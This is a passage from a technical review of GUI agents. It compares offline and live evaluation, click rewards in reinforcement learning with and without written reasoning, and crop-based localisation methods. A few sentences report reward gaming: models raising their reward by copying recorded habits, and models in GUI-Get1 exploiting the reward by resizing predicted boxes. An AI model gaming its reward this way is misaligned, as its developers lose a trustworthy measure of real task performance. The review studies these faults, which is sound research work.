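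$$\tilde r(s, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \tilde a(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An action that scores 1 is valid, provided the recording is right, but an action that scores 0 may be wrong or may only differ from the recorded one.

*GUI-Libra* includes a small numerical example of how badly this can mislead. Applied to the dark theme step, it compares two agents:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
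|---|---|---|
| Taps the words, as recorded | 20% | 40% |
| Searches the settings (valid, no credit) | 70% | 10% |
| Taps the switch (wrong) | 10% | 50% |
| Offline score | 20% | 40% |
| Real success rate | 90% | 50% |

Agent 2 scores twice as high offline, but it leaves the user with the wrong setting half the time.

Qu and colleagues found that thinking often makes an agent's decisions more varied, so traces could produce the same pattern in a milder form. The *GUI-Libra* experiments don't measure how many of the extra decisions are valid, so this variety isn't grounds for dismissing every offline loss.

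Real cases suggest that the problem is large. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) cites an agent whose success rate was 12% offline but 36% on the live websites, so it treats offline success on whole tasks as a lower bound on the true rate. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) similarly argues that matching one recorded path reduces the task to imitation.

Some recordings are also wrong. *GUI-Libra* puts errors in action types and coordinates at roughly 20% of AndroidControl. To clean the benchmark, it used a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, to check whether each recorded action fitted the instruction for that step. The model rejected 102 of 500 sampled steps, leaving the 398 used in the test. The model's judgement can be wrong, and this check would not catch a step with several valid actions. But *AndroidControl-Curated* (2025) separately found the same kinds of fault: vague tasks,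 wrong labels, and steps where more than one action would work. After its corrections, success on some tasks went from 0% to nearly 75%.

### What an offline score guarantees

The team also worked out how far an offline score can guarantee live success:

$$J \ge 1 - H \cdot C \cdot (1 - M - \eta)$$

*J* is the probability of finishing a live task, *H* is the maximum number of steps, and *M* is offline step accuracy. *η* is the average probability, on recorded screens, that the agent picks a valid action but gets no credit for it. *C* measures how different the screens the agent reaches are from the recorded ones. If the agent reaches a screen three times as often as that screen appears in the recordings, *C* is at least 3.

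The proof is short. It assumes that a task can fail only if the agent takes at least one invalid action.

1. On a typical recorded screen, the probability of an invalid action is whatever is left after the credited and the uncredited valid ones, 1 − *M* − *η*.
2. The agent's own screens may be harder than the recorded ones, but by the definition of *C* its probability of an invalid action at any given step is at most *C* times as large.
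3. The probability of at least one invalid action in *H* steps is at most the sum of the probabilities for each step, which gives the factor *H*.

For example, suppose a task takes ten steps, the agent's offline accuracy is 90%, and another 8% of its choices are valid but uncredited. If the agent sees the same mix of screens as in the recordings, *C* is 1 and the guaranteed success rate is 80%. If *C* is 3, the guaranteed rate falls to 40%, even though the offline score is the same.

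The formula guarantees nothing for the agents in these experiments. GUI-Libra-3B has an offline accuracy of 55.8% on AndroidControl with the overall goal, and AndroidWorld allows it 20 steps. Even with *C* at 1, the right-hand side is above zero only if more than 39% of the model's choices are valid but uncredited. The formula also requires every screen the agent reaches to appear somewhere in the recordings, which is least likely after a mistake. It helps explain how an offline score can mislead, but it isn't useful for predicting how many tasks an agent will finish.

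Offline scores still partly predict success on live tasks. Qu and colleagues compared six models and found that offline step accuracy accounted for 48% of the variation in AndroidWorld success. Their semi-online test, which also uses recorded screens, accounted for 62%. Both figures are rough because they come from only six models. The thinking variant of Qwen3-VL-4B had the lowest offline accuracy of the six but beat two of the others on AndroidWorld.

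### Keeping reinforcement learning close to its starting point

Partial verifiability affects training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning, the scoring program marks the recorded action as right and every alternative as wrong, so a model can earn more reward by copying habits in the recordings without getting better at the tasks.

The team saw signs of this in runs that let the model change freely. The training reward kept rising, but performance on both AndroidControl and AndroidWorld got worse, and the model's choices became much less varied. They therefore added a small penalty for moving away from the supervised model, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Many similar projects leave this penalty out.

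With a moderate penalty, GUI-Libra-3B finished 29 live tasks, compared with 25 without it, which isn't a reliable difference on its own. The penalty had a clearer effect on how closely offline scores tracked live scores. Across models saved at different points in training, the correlation between the two was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it. Both figures combine 3B and 7B models, so some of the correlation may only reflect the larger model doing better on everything.

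A further change reduces the push against outputs that don't match the recording. Its strength depends on *p*, the share of the eight sampled outputs that do match:

$$\lambda = \min(\lambda_0 + \kappa\, p,\; 1)$$

Training multiplies every negative advantage by *λ*. In the team's 4B model, which starts from Qwen3-VL, *λ*₀ is 0.5 and *κ* is 1.5. If one output in eight matches, the others get 69% of the usual penalty, and if three or more match, the others get the full penalty. The idea is that the outputs that don't match may well include valid alternatives when few match, but are more likely to be mistakes when many do.

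This raised the 4B model's AndroidWorld score from 39.1% to 42.6%, a gain of four tasks. The team warns that the method is sensitive to its settings. The 7B model's settings don't fit the idea behind the method. With *λ*₀ at 1.4 and *κ* at −0.5, the penalty is slightly weaker only when seven of the eight outputs match, so it has almost no effect.

Localisation is much simpler, with one correct element and one action. When the team trained models on localisation alone, accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 and ScreenSpot-Pro rose together and then levelled off. The correlation between the two scores was about 0.98, even without a penalty for drifting.

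### Adding practice at finding elements

Localisation is easy to score and train. The team tested whether extra training on it would improve the whole agent, using their 4B and 8B models, both based on Qwen3-VL. They added 20,000 localisation examples to the 40,000 steps used in reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy in per cent without and then with the added examples.

| Benchmark | 4B | 8B |
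|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 92.3 → 94.6 | 90.7 → 94.8 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 54.3 → 61.4 | 54.1 → 59.9 |
| Mind2Web | 49.1 → 43.9 | 50.3 → 49.5 |
| AndroidControl, overall goal | 59.8 → 61.3 | 65.6 → 61.7 |
| AndroidControl, step instruction | 87.7 → 84.9 | 88.7 → 86.4 |

Localisation improved in all four comparisons, by as much as 7.1 points. Step accuracy fell in five of six comparisons, most of all on Mind2Web, where the 4B model lost 5.2 points. The AndroidControl changes are less certain, since 1.5 points on that test is only six steps.

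The team thinks the two kinds of training compete, with practice at finding elements weakening the model's reasoning about what to do. A simpler possible explanation is that the model had less practice at choosing actions. If the number of training updates stayed the same, a third of them went to localisation instead. A run with the same amount of practice at multi-step tasks would show which explanation is right. The team doesn't give live results for the models with added localisation examples, so the effect on finished tasks is unknown.

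## Reinforcement learning with and without a written thought

GUI-Libra's models learned to write traces from examples before reinforcement learning began. In early 2025 several teams skipped that step. They asked a general model to think before each click and rewarded it when the click landed in the right place. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason about mathematics from rewards for correct answers, had made this approach popular. Some teams soon found that their models located elements about as well, or better, without writing a thought first.

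### Rewards for a click

Lu, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *UI-R1*, add up three rewards, each worth 0 or 1:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{type}} + R_{\text{click}}$$

The format reward requires a thought and an answer, each inside its own tags. The type reward requires the right kind of action, and the click reward requires a point inside the element's box. *GUI-R1* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward for typed text that is close enough to the recorded text. Both projects use GRPO, which compares each output's reward with those of the others in its group.

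The click reward is the same for every point in the box. In *GTA1*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) see this as the reward's main advantage over supervised training.

The table applies the UI-R1 reward to the earlier example of removing an email attachment, with the same clicks on the cross and just beside it.

| Thought | Action | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The cross beside the file removes it." | Click at (611, 309) | 3 | +0.90 |
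| "The screen shows a calendar." | Click at (611, 309) | 3 | +0.90 |
| "The cross beside the file removes it." | Click at (592, 312) | 2 | −0.30 |
| "I should remove the file." | Type "March" | 1 | −1.51 |

The sentence about the calendar is false, but training reinforces it just as much as the true sentence above it. In the third output, training makes a correct thought less likely because the click missed by eight pixels.

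Over many samples, the luck of single clicks averages out. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, the average push that the click reward gives to a thought *z* is

$$P(\text{hit} \mid x, z) - P(\text{hit} \mid x)$$

where *x* stands for everything the model receives. A thought becomes more common if the clicks that follow it land more often than the model's average. If the model finds the cross equally well whatever it has just written, the difference is zero for every thought, and the click reward does nothing to improve them. The thoughts stay anyway, because an output without one loses the format point.

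*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) explains theoretically when rewarding only actions produces useful thinking. The starting model must already contain behaviours that a thought can trigger. A model trained on many worked solutions in mathematics probably does. It is less obvious what a written thought would trigger in a model that only has to find a visible button.

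GUI-R1's training is consistent with this. The model's outputs first got shorter and then gradually longer, but it never started to question and correct its own reasoning without being told to, which is known as an "aha moment". Luo and colleagues suspect that training on single screenshots gave it no chance to trace back through a series of wrong actions.

They also varied the weight of the format reward. Their average score on AndroidControl and GUI Odyssey was 46.5% with 80% of the weight on format and 49.8% with 20%. They attribute the gain to the stronger emphasis on correct answers. But GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so if all the outputs in a group have the right format, the advantages are the same at either setting. The difference must come from groups with some format errors, or from variation between training runs.

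Rewards for form can also fail badly. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit (2025), in *An Efficient Training Pipeline for Reasoning Graphical User Interface Agents*, gave one point for format, one for staying under 100 tokens and one for the right location, so two of the three points didn't depend on finding anything. One of their models collapsed after about 500 updates and eventually earned nothing for location.

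### Shorter outputs and more data

UI-R1-3B starts from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and learns from 136 examples, writing a thought before each answer. A later version, UI-R1-E-3B, uses 2,000 examples, and its training first rewards shorter thoughts and then removes them. Localisation accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro is 17.8% for the original and 33.5% for the later version, whose outputs are less than a fifth as long. The corresponding 7B models score 26.4% and 39.2%.

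These gaps are poor evidence against thinking, because the later version had about 15 times as much data. Lu and colleagues also ran a better comparison. They trained five versions of the 3B model for eight epochs each: one with thoughts, one without thoughts, one with the length reward, and two that switched between the length reward and no thoughts, in opposite orders. Rewarding short thoughts first and then training without thoughts worked best. The chart of the ScreenSpot-Pro results runs only from about 28% to 34%, so most of the 15.7-point gap between the two published 3B models probably came from the extra data.

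Even the benefit of the original training is uncertain. Lu and colleagues report that the untrained 3B model scored 11.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro with very long outputs, so it was evidently reasoning before it clicked. For the same model, Yang and colleagues report 25.9% and *UI-AGILE* (Lian, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 22.7%, both higher than the 17.8% that UI-R1-3B scored after training. A prompt that asks for reasoning may have made the untrained model's score much lower, in which case part of the gain from training only reversed that drop.

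Luo and colleagues trained GUI-R1 on 3,000 examples. To select them, they had a 7B model attempt each candidate ten times and dropped those it always or never got right, since identical rewards within a group provide no training signal. On ScreenSpot-Pro, their 3B model averaged 25.2%, compared with 13.8% for a model with supervised training on the same examples. This is a strong result for reinforcement learning on a small dataset, but it is little evidence about whether written thoughts help, because the team didn't train a version that clicks without writing one.

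In *GUI-G1*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 17,000 examples and found three faults in the usual training recipe. The thinking template encouraged long reasoning, which made localisation worse. Models exploited the reward by changing the size of the boxes they predicted, and training neglected the hard examples. Zhou and colleagues switched to a template that encourages direct answers, and also changed the reward and the training update. The resulting model, GUI-G1-3B, scores 37.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, but this score reflects the combined effect of all three changes.

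### Direct clicks in GTA1

GTA1 has the clearest published results. Yang and colleagues started from UI-TARS-1.5-7B and trained it on a mixture of public datasets with four combinations of rewards. For the "overlap" reward, the model has to predict the element's whole box. The "thought" reward is the usual format reward. The table gives localisation accuracy in per cent and adds a third benchmark, OSWorld-G, which covers Linux screens.

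| Rewards in training | ScreenSpot-Pro | ScreenSpot-v2 | OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 50.1 | 92.4 | 67.7 |
| Click and thought | 46.9 | 93.2 | 67.0 |
| Click and overlap | 42.2 | 89.2 | 59.2 |
| Click, overlap and thought | 44.5 | 89.3 | 59.9 |

With the click reward, adding a thought lowered the ScreenSpot-Pro score by 3.2 points, or about 51 items. That is about 1.8 standard errors if the two results are independent, which is suggestive but could be chance. On ScreenSpot-v2, the thought raised the score by 0.8 points. With the overlap reward, it raised the scores on all three benchmarks, including by 2.3 points on ScreenSpot-Pro. The choice between a point and a box affected the scores much more than the thought did.

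The paper is inconsistent about whether thinking degrades localisation. Its review of earlier work says it does, but its discussion of the experiments describes minimal differences, which fits the numbers better. According to the discussion, models trained with and without thoughts often succeed on different items, probably because training is unstable.

Yang and colleagues also trained a 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL on AndroidControl, this time giving it the overall task and the earlier steps as well as the instruction. Localisation on AndroidControl was similar with and without thoughts, but task success on AndroidWorld was 44% with thoughts and 39% without. They describe this as a benefit to grounding in changing environments. But if localisation was no better, the extra successes more likely came from better decisions. The gap is only about six tasks, which would be weak evidence alone, but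 GUI-Libra's live results are consistent with it.

An agent can still reason when its clicking model writes no thought. In GTA1's full system, a separate planner such as OpenAI's o3 writes a thought and a proposal like "Click the 'Format...' button in the Find and Replace dialog". The clicking model receives only the proposal and the screenshot, and returns a pair of coordinates.

This division makes it possible to improve one part at a time. Replacing the 7B clicking model with a 32B one raises localisation on ScreenSpot-Pro from 50.1% to 63.6%, but task success on OSWorld-Verified only from 53.1% to 55.4%. Keeping the 7B model and replacing o3 with GPT-5 raises task success to 61.0%. On OSWorld-Verified, then, better planning was worth more than a large improvement in aim. (On WindowsAgentArena, a similar test in Windows, the larger clicking model helped slightly more than the better planner.)

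All the rewards so far are based on a single step, so they can't reinforce a thought for helping three screens later. *ARPO* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards the agent for completing a whole task. The agent, built on UI-TARS-1.5-7B, writes a thought before every action, and training raised its OSWorld score from 23.5% to 29.9%. The 128 training tasks came from OSWorld, and the agent improved much less on tasks outside the training set. Whole-task rewards seem the most likely to make thoughts useful, but the team didn't train an agent without thoughts for comparison.

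### A short thought in UI-AGILE

Lian and colleagues tested both sides of the trade-off in one experiment by training versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 9,000 examples with no thought, a short thought or a thought of any length.

Training with thoughts of unrestricted length gave significantly better results on AndroidControl than training without thoughts, but slightly worse localisation, and it took twice as long. Short thoughts gave better localisation than unrestricted ones and did about as well on AndroidControl, while adding only about 18% to the training time of a model without thoughts.

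Inaccurate taps can't explain much of the loss on AndroidControl, because Lian and colleagues' measure of localisation there accepts any tap within 14% of the screen's width. That is 151 pixels on a phone 1,080 pixels wide. They say the model without thoughts does badly at predicting actions other than clicks. GPT-4V's gains with Chain-of-Action-Thought likewise came mostly from typing and stopping at the right time.

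To keep thoughts short, the team added a reward for length. A thought of 120 to 200 characters earns the full point. The reward falls smoothly to zero at 50 and 300 characters, so a thought of 85 or 250 characters earns half a point. It applies only to localisation examples, and only if the click is right, so thoughts for other actions can be any length. The reward depends on the length of a thought and not on its content, so a complete sentence of 150 characters about a calendar would still earn the full point if the click hit the cross.

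Other changes to training had clearer effects on localisation. One replaces the all-or-nothing click reward with

$$R = 1 + e^{-4d^2}$$

for a click inside the box, where *d* is 0 at the centre and 1 at the edge. A click at the centre earns 2, and a click just inside the edge earns about 1.02. Another crops the screenshot and tries again whenever every sampled click misses. Otherwise, between 19% and 38% of the examples would have taught the model nothing in the first epoch. Lian and colleagues credit these changes with improvements of 10% and 12.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro, while they call the localisation advantage of having no thought slight.

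### Thoughts with spatial content

The argument for thinking is that a different kind of written thought might help where free-form thoughts don't. "I should remove the file" doesn't help an agent find a tiny cross, but a thought that describes or locates the cross might.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InfiGUI-R1*, apply this idea to the training examples. They convert each screen's accessibility tree into a short text that gives the positions of the relevant elements. A language model without access to the image reasons from this text and chooses an action. If the action is correct, they use the reasoning to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which receives the screenshot instead of the text. The reasoning can therefore include coordinates and spatial relations, which OpenCUA's thoughts largely lack.

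However, Liu and colleagues keep steps that the untrained model gets wrong when given the overall goal but right once it receives the sub-goal for that step. On those steps, the model can already find the element when it knows what to look for, so it may well be learning from the traces which element to choose rather than how to locate it.

Their reinforcement learning also rewards the content of the thought. A separate language model extracts the sub-goal from the thought and scores its similarity to the annotated sub-goal. This score counts only when some detail of the action is wrong. If the agent correctly chooses to tap but taps the wrong place, it gets 0.2 when its thought had the wrong sub-goal and up to 0.4 when the sub-goal was right, compared with 1 for a fully correct action. In the email example, the agent that missed the cross by eight pixels would get some credit for identifying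 the right sub-goal.

InfiGUI-R1-3B scores 35.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, the same as UI-TARS-7B, and reaches 71.1% step accuracy on AndroidControl when given only the overall goal. Its training data includes AndroidControl recordings, which helps its score there. Liu and colleagues don't report results for a version without reasoning, so the contribution of the reasoning traces is unknown.

The next table compares it with the other small models, all of which start from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The scores come from Lian and colleagues.

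| Model | Training examples | Text before the click | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-R1-3B | 136 | Free thought | 17.8% |
| GUI-R1-3B | 3,000 | Free thought | 30.9% |
| UI-R1-E-3B | 2,000 | None | 33.5% |
| InfiGUI-R1-3B | 32,000 | Thought trained on spatial traces | 35.7% |
| GUI-G1-3B | 17,000 | Little or none | 37.1% |
| UI-AGILE-3B | 9,000 | Short thought | 37.9% |

The last four models score within 4.4 points of one another, although one writes no thought and another, InfiGUI-R1, learned from elaborate spatial reasoning. They also differ in data and rewards, which could hide small effects. But if the spatial reasoning traces helped a lot, InfiGUI-R1 should have come out ahead, especially as it had the most training examples, though about half of those were general maths and image tasks.

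Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit compared three kinds of training on one dataset. They filtered 4.8 million synthetic examples down to 12,000 by keeping those that Qwen2.5-VL-3B got wrong, removing mislabelled ones and selecting for variety. GPT-4o mini then wrote a reasoning trace for each, with the correct region highlighted. When the same parts of the model were trained, localisation accuracy on ScreenSpot was 81.4% after supervised training, both with and without traces, and 83.9% after reinforcement learning with thoughts. They did not test reinforcement learning without thoughts, so the gain could come from reinforcement learning alone.

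Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit read 100 predictions and found that the model trained by reinforcement learning mostly repeated or rephrased the instruction, then named the target. For "play the next song", it wrote that it should click on the right arrow icon. They call this shallow, since they had hoped for an analysis of the whole screen. But this rewording replaces the button's purpose with a description of its appearance, which a model can look for. UI-Ins, another model from 2025, uses this kind of rewording as its main method and treats different ways of phrasing the instruction as different lines of reasoning.

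One result from the same paper is evidence against a large benefit from rewording instructions. The model trained by reinforcement learning scored 83.9% with the original instructions and 83.6% with instructions from a planner, which included the element's appearance and position as well as its function. Perhaps the model could already do the rewording itself, or perhaps the planner sometimes described the wrong element.

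The difficulty with small targets may be keeping a stable focus on them. In controlled experiments, *Spatially Stable GUI Grounding via Zoom Consistency Loss* (ICML 2026) found that models already recognize what the target looks like but lack a stable focus on one place when the screen is crowded and the resolution is high. A better description of the target would do little to fix that problem.

### Learning when to think

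A model that thinks before every click wastes most of that effort on easy screens. UI-R1-E's length reward is one way to reduce the waste, because it gives the model a budget that depends on how hard the example is:

$$L_{\text{budget}} = p\,\bar{L} + (1 - p)\,L_{\max}$$

Here *p* is the share of sampled outputs that are correct, *L̄* is the average length of the correct ones, and *L*ₘₐₓ is the longest output allowed. Suppose correct outputs average 80 tokens and the limit is 400. If six of eight outputs are correct, the budget is 160 tokens. If only one is correct, the budget rises to 360.

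Correct outputs receive a larger bonus the further they are under the token budget. With a budget of 160 tokens, a correct output of 80 tokens receives a bonus of 0.75, and one of 320 tokens receives only 0.1. Wrong outputs receive a smaller penalty when they are longer, 0.55 at 80 tokens and 0.1 at 320, which encourages longer outputs on tasks where the model tends to fail.

Because UI-R1-E then removes thoughts completely, its final results don't show how well the model learned to adjust, but they do show how much text can be cut when the task is localisation. On the easier ScreenSpot benchmark, average output length fell from 469 in UI-R1-3B to 114 in UI-R1-E, while accuracy rose from 83.3% to 89.2%, again with the help of more data.

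Some language models switch more explicitly between thinking and answering directly. In *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026), the model starts each output with a token that selects one of these modes. It first learns both formats from paired examples, then learns when to use each through reinforcement learning. AdaptThink, one of several similar methods in the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), bases the choice on the difficulty of the problem.

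For a GUI agent, such a switch could follow a simple rule. If thinking costs *c* in units of reward, it is worthwhile on a given screen when

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{think}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{direct}) > c$$

Qu and colleagues found that thinking helps mainly where the direct answer is usually wrong, so the left-hand side should be large on a few difficult steps and near zero or negative on many easy ones. A trained switch might also recognise steps where the model gives the same wrong direct answer every time. Sampling several answers and checking for disagreement would miss those steps.

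Using recorded steps to reward this switch is risky because valid alternatives to the recorded action receive no reward. Training could therefore teach the agent to stop thinking on screens with several ways forward, where thinking may help a live agent most. Training the switch on pure localisation, which has one correct element, would avoid this bias, but the switch would mostly learn to answer directly.

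## Traces that mark or enlarge parts of the screen

Some GUI models use their intermediate steps to mark a point on the screenshot or crop part of it, then examine the new image before clicking. A written thought such as "the cross beside the file name removes it" leaves the image unchanged. On screens with very small targets, one extra look at a crop has improved localisation by about four points, even in models not trained with crops. Free-form thoughts under reinforcement learning brought no such reliable gain.

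### A small icon on a large screen

Suppose the email draft with the wrong invoice is open on a 4K display (3,840 by 2,160 pixels). The cross that removes the attachment is 24 by 24 pixels, about the size of the median target in ScreenSpot-Pro. The model accepts images of up to 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, so software halves the screenshot's width and height. Qwen2.5-VL divides an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and merges four neighbouring patches into one token, so each token covers 28 by 28 pixels.

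| Image given to the model | Size of the cross | Pixels in the cross | Area in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole screen, shrunk to 1,920 × 1,080 | 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.18 |
| Crop of 1,920 × 1,080 at original size | 24 × 24 | 576 | 0.73 |
| Crop of 960 × 540, enlarged to twice its size | 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 2.94 |

The first crop restores detail lost when the screenshot was shrunk. The second adds no further detail, but it spreads the cross over about three tokens.

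Shrinking blends each block of four pixels into one, so thin strokes fade into the background. The cross may then look just like a small download arrow next to it. Imagine two screens, *s*₁ and *s*₂, that differ only in which of these icons is on the left. If the encoder *e* produces the same tokens for both, then

$$e(s_1) = e(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; p(z, a \mid g, e(s_1)) = p(z, a \mid g, e(s_2))$$

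The model will write any given thoughts *z* and make any given click *a* with the same probability on both screens, however long the thoughts are. A crop can let the model tell the screens apart because it is a new input, in which the two icons may look different.

Encoders rarely lose all visual detail, and a written thought may help a model use the faint detail that remains. Cropping a 4K image adds no pixels for a model that already accepts the whole image at full size, but it leaves fewer other elements to confuse with the target.

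### Ways of looking again

An early method, *Improved GUI Grounding via Iterative Narrowing* (2024), ran the same untrained model repeatedly on smaller and smaller regions. *GUI-Spotlight* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to choose the regions itself. At each turn, the model writes a thought and then cuts out a rectangle, takes a quarter of the image or searches for a colour. Finally, it gives a point in one of the crops, which software converts to a position on the full screen. Training began with 2,561 example dialogues, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded good crops as well as the final click.

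GUI-Cursor, from Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback*, moves a cursor. Software draws the cursor in the middle of the screenshot. The model writes a thought about where the target is relative to the cursor, then gives a new position or stops. After each move, software redraws the cursor, so the model can see where its coordinates landed. (OpenCUA's red marker does a similar job when another model writes training traces, but it shows the correct click.)

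The reward depends on how close the cursor ends to the target. It includes penalties for stopping in the wrong place, leaving the target after reaching it, ending further away than the first guess and repeating a position. Without the penalty for stopping in the wrong place, the model almost never made a second move. If the screen is larger than 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the model makes its first guess on the whole screen and then works in a crop of that size around the guess.

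Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measure Twice, Click Once*, have the model propose five points in a single output. Software draws them on the screenshot as numbered markers, and the same model then acts as a critic and ranks them. The markers show the critic where each pair of coordinates falls, but they don't show the screen in more detail. During training, the reward for spreading the points out grows as the critic becomes more reliable.

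*Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (Shi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduced SPARK, a method that needs no training, in November. The model describes the target and its surroundings in words. Software measures which parts of the image the model attends to at those words, and crops the image around them. The model then predicts a point in each of up to four crops, and a vote that favours confident predictions decides between them. In one example, the model clicked a control labelled "LF" although its description correctly named "UTF-8", the control next to it.

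### Gains over a single answer

The table gives localisation accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro in per cent, with each study's own score for the original model.

| Method | Original model | One answer | With the method | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Spotlight | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.8 | 38.7 | Varies |
| GUI-Spotlight | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 38.7 | 52.8 | Varies |
| GUI-Cursor | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.8 | 56.5 | Up to 3 |
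| GUI-Cursor | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 38.7 | 58.1 | Up to 3 |
| Proposer and critic | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 42.0 | 47.3 | 1 |
| Proposer and critic | Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.1 | 58.7 | 1 |
| SPARK | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.3 | 52.5 | Up to 4, plus calls for descriptions |
| SPARK | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 42.1 | 58.2 | Up to 4, plus calls for descriptions |
| SPARK | Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8 | 68.7 | Up to 4, plus calls for descriptions |

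All the methods except SPARK also train the model, so their gains aren't due only to looking again. With GUI-Cursor, the trained Qwen2.5-VL model scores 45.3% with one step, 56.0% with two and 56.5% with up to four. So 18.5 points of its 29.7-point gain come before any second look. The first crop adds 10.7 points, and further cursor moves add 0.5, or about eight items. The second step adds only 0.12 seconds per item. On ScreenSpot-v2, where targets are larger, looking again raises accuracy by 0.7 points.

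Training can account for even more of the gain outside GUIs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, trained two models with a crop-and-zoom tool and tested each checkpoint with and without it. For every checkpoint, they split the tool's effect into two parts:

$$\text{effect of tool} = \text{failures corrected} - \text{successes lost}$$

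Most of the improvement also appeared when the models had no tool. Training mainly reduced the number of successes lost and did little to help the models correct failures. Much of GUI-Spotlight's gain may therefore come from better aim on the first look. On OSWorld-G, the version based on UI-TARS-1.5-7B improved only from 61.9% to 62.7%.

The critic's gain depends heavily on the baseline. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gain is 8.6 points over the 50.1% that Wang and colleagues measured for a single answer, but about four points over the 54.8% that Shi and colleagues measured or the 54.6% that Alibaba reports for the instruct variant. Training raised the 4B model's accuracy to 56.4%, compared with 46.4% for a direct answer in the same study. But Alibaba reports 59.5% for the 4B instruct variant answering directly, so a critic may not beat a single answer obtained with a good prompt and image settings.

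Better localisation can also help an agent finish tasks. With o3 as the planner, the Qwen-based GUI-Cursor completed 57.1% of OSWorld tasks within 50 steps, compared with GTA1-7B's 53.1% within 100. The two clicking models differ in their starting model and training, so we can't credit all the extra successes to the second look.

### More calls or more detail

A second look also requires a second model call, and the extra computation alone might improve the answer. GUI-G2-7B, a localisation model, scores 47.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Voting among several of its predictions raises the score to 47.9%, while Zhao and colleagues report that a single crop around its first guess raises it to 52.1%. The same kind of crop raises GTA1-7B's score from 50.1% to 54.0%. The crop seems to matter much more than extra attempts, even though neither model was trained with these crops.

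More calls can reduce a model's accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues had the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B move a cursor over several steps, its accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 fell from 88.8% to 36.3%. The model couldn't reliably interpret the visual feedback. In a simpler test, it often couldn't tell whether a cursor was inside a red box on a white background unless the box was near the centre.

The untrained 4B model that Wang and colleagues tested had a similar problem. It scored 46.4% with a direct answer but only 29.3% when it proposed five points and then chose one. At least one of the five was correct on only 41.2% of items, so the proposals were weak as well as the critic's choice among them.

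Shi and colleagues tested SPARK with Qwen3-VL-8B under different limits on image detail and description length. Raising the limit on visual tokens per crop from a quarter of the usual amount to the full amount increased accuracy from 63.6% to 68.7%. Changing the limit on description length from a quarter to twice the usual amount left accuracy between 68.1% and 68.7%. This is the clearest evidence that image detail is more useful than extra text here. Longer descriptions might still help, because a higher limit doesn't force the model to write more.

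But detail explains only part of SPARK's gain. Much of the gain comes from voting among several predictions, which takes extra computation. Picking one of the predictions at random gives 54.9%, almost exactly the score for a single look at the full screen, and using only the last crop gives 58.1%, while voting gives 68.7%. Voting added little for GUI-G2, perhaps because its predictions didn't come from different crops and so tended to share the same errors.

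The written descriptions add less than the crops. MVP, an earlier method that also chooses crops from the model's attention but doesn't use descriptions, scores 65.2% with the same limit of four crops. SPARK scores 67.0% when it uses a simple majority vote, as MVP does. The difference of 1.8 points, about 28 items, is a rough estimate of what the descriptions add. Crops without descriptions had already added 10.4 points to the score of a single answer.

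A crop can be too tight. With the same visual token budget, SPARK scored 65.0% with its smallest fixed crop size and 67.7% with its largest. It scored 68.7% when the crop size varied with the surroundings. In the email example, a crop showing only the cross would make the icon clear but wouldn't show which file it removes.

Thoughts may be more useful when the model has a new image to interpret. GUI-Cursor's accuracy fell significantly without its thoughts, whereas GTA1, which clicks after viewing the screen once, did about as well without them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that describing the cursor's position relative to the target helps the model check it.

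### A second look that confirms the mistake

Checking can also make a wrong answer seem certain. In one of GUI-Cursor's failures, the model is told to start the TimeQuest Timing Analyzer from a toolbar. It puts the cursor on the wrong icon, checks again, writes that the button "appears to be correctly identified" and stops. In another, it has to find the control for deleting blank audio tracks. It puts the cursor on a checkbox, then moves to the OK button as though it had already ticked the box.

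The second look sometimes works as intended. In one example, the model is asked to find "Edit Class Settings", detects that the cursor is on "Class Defaults" instead, and moves it to the correct button.

A crop can't help if the target is outside it, which happens on 10.3% of ScreenSpot-Pro items because GUI-Cursor's first guess is too far away. Zhao and colleagues tested whether the model could detect this. It reported a missing target in 31% of cases where the target was missing, but also in 20% of those where it was present. Out of 1,000 items, that is about 32 correct warnings and 179 false ones, so an agent that zoomed out after every warning would abandon far more good crops than bad ones.

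Critics are least reliable at catching plausible mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that untrained models could easily reject random points but had trouble telling the target from wrong points that a model had proposed, which often landed on real buttons nearby. A numbered marker can also cover part of a tiny icon and hide the detail the critic needs.

### Thoughts that point to objects

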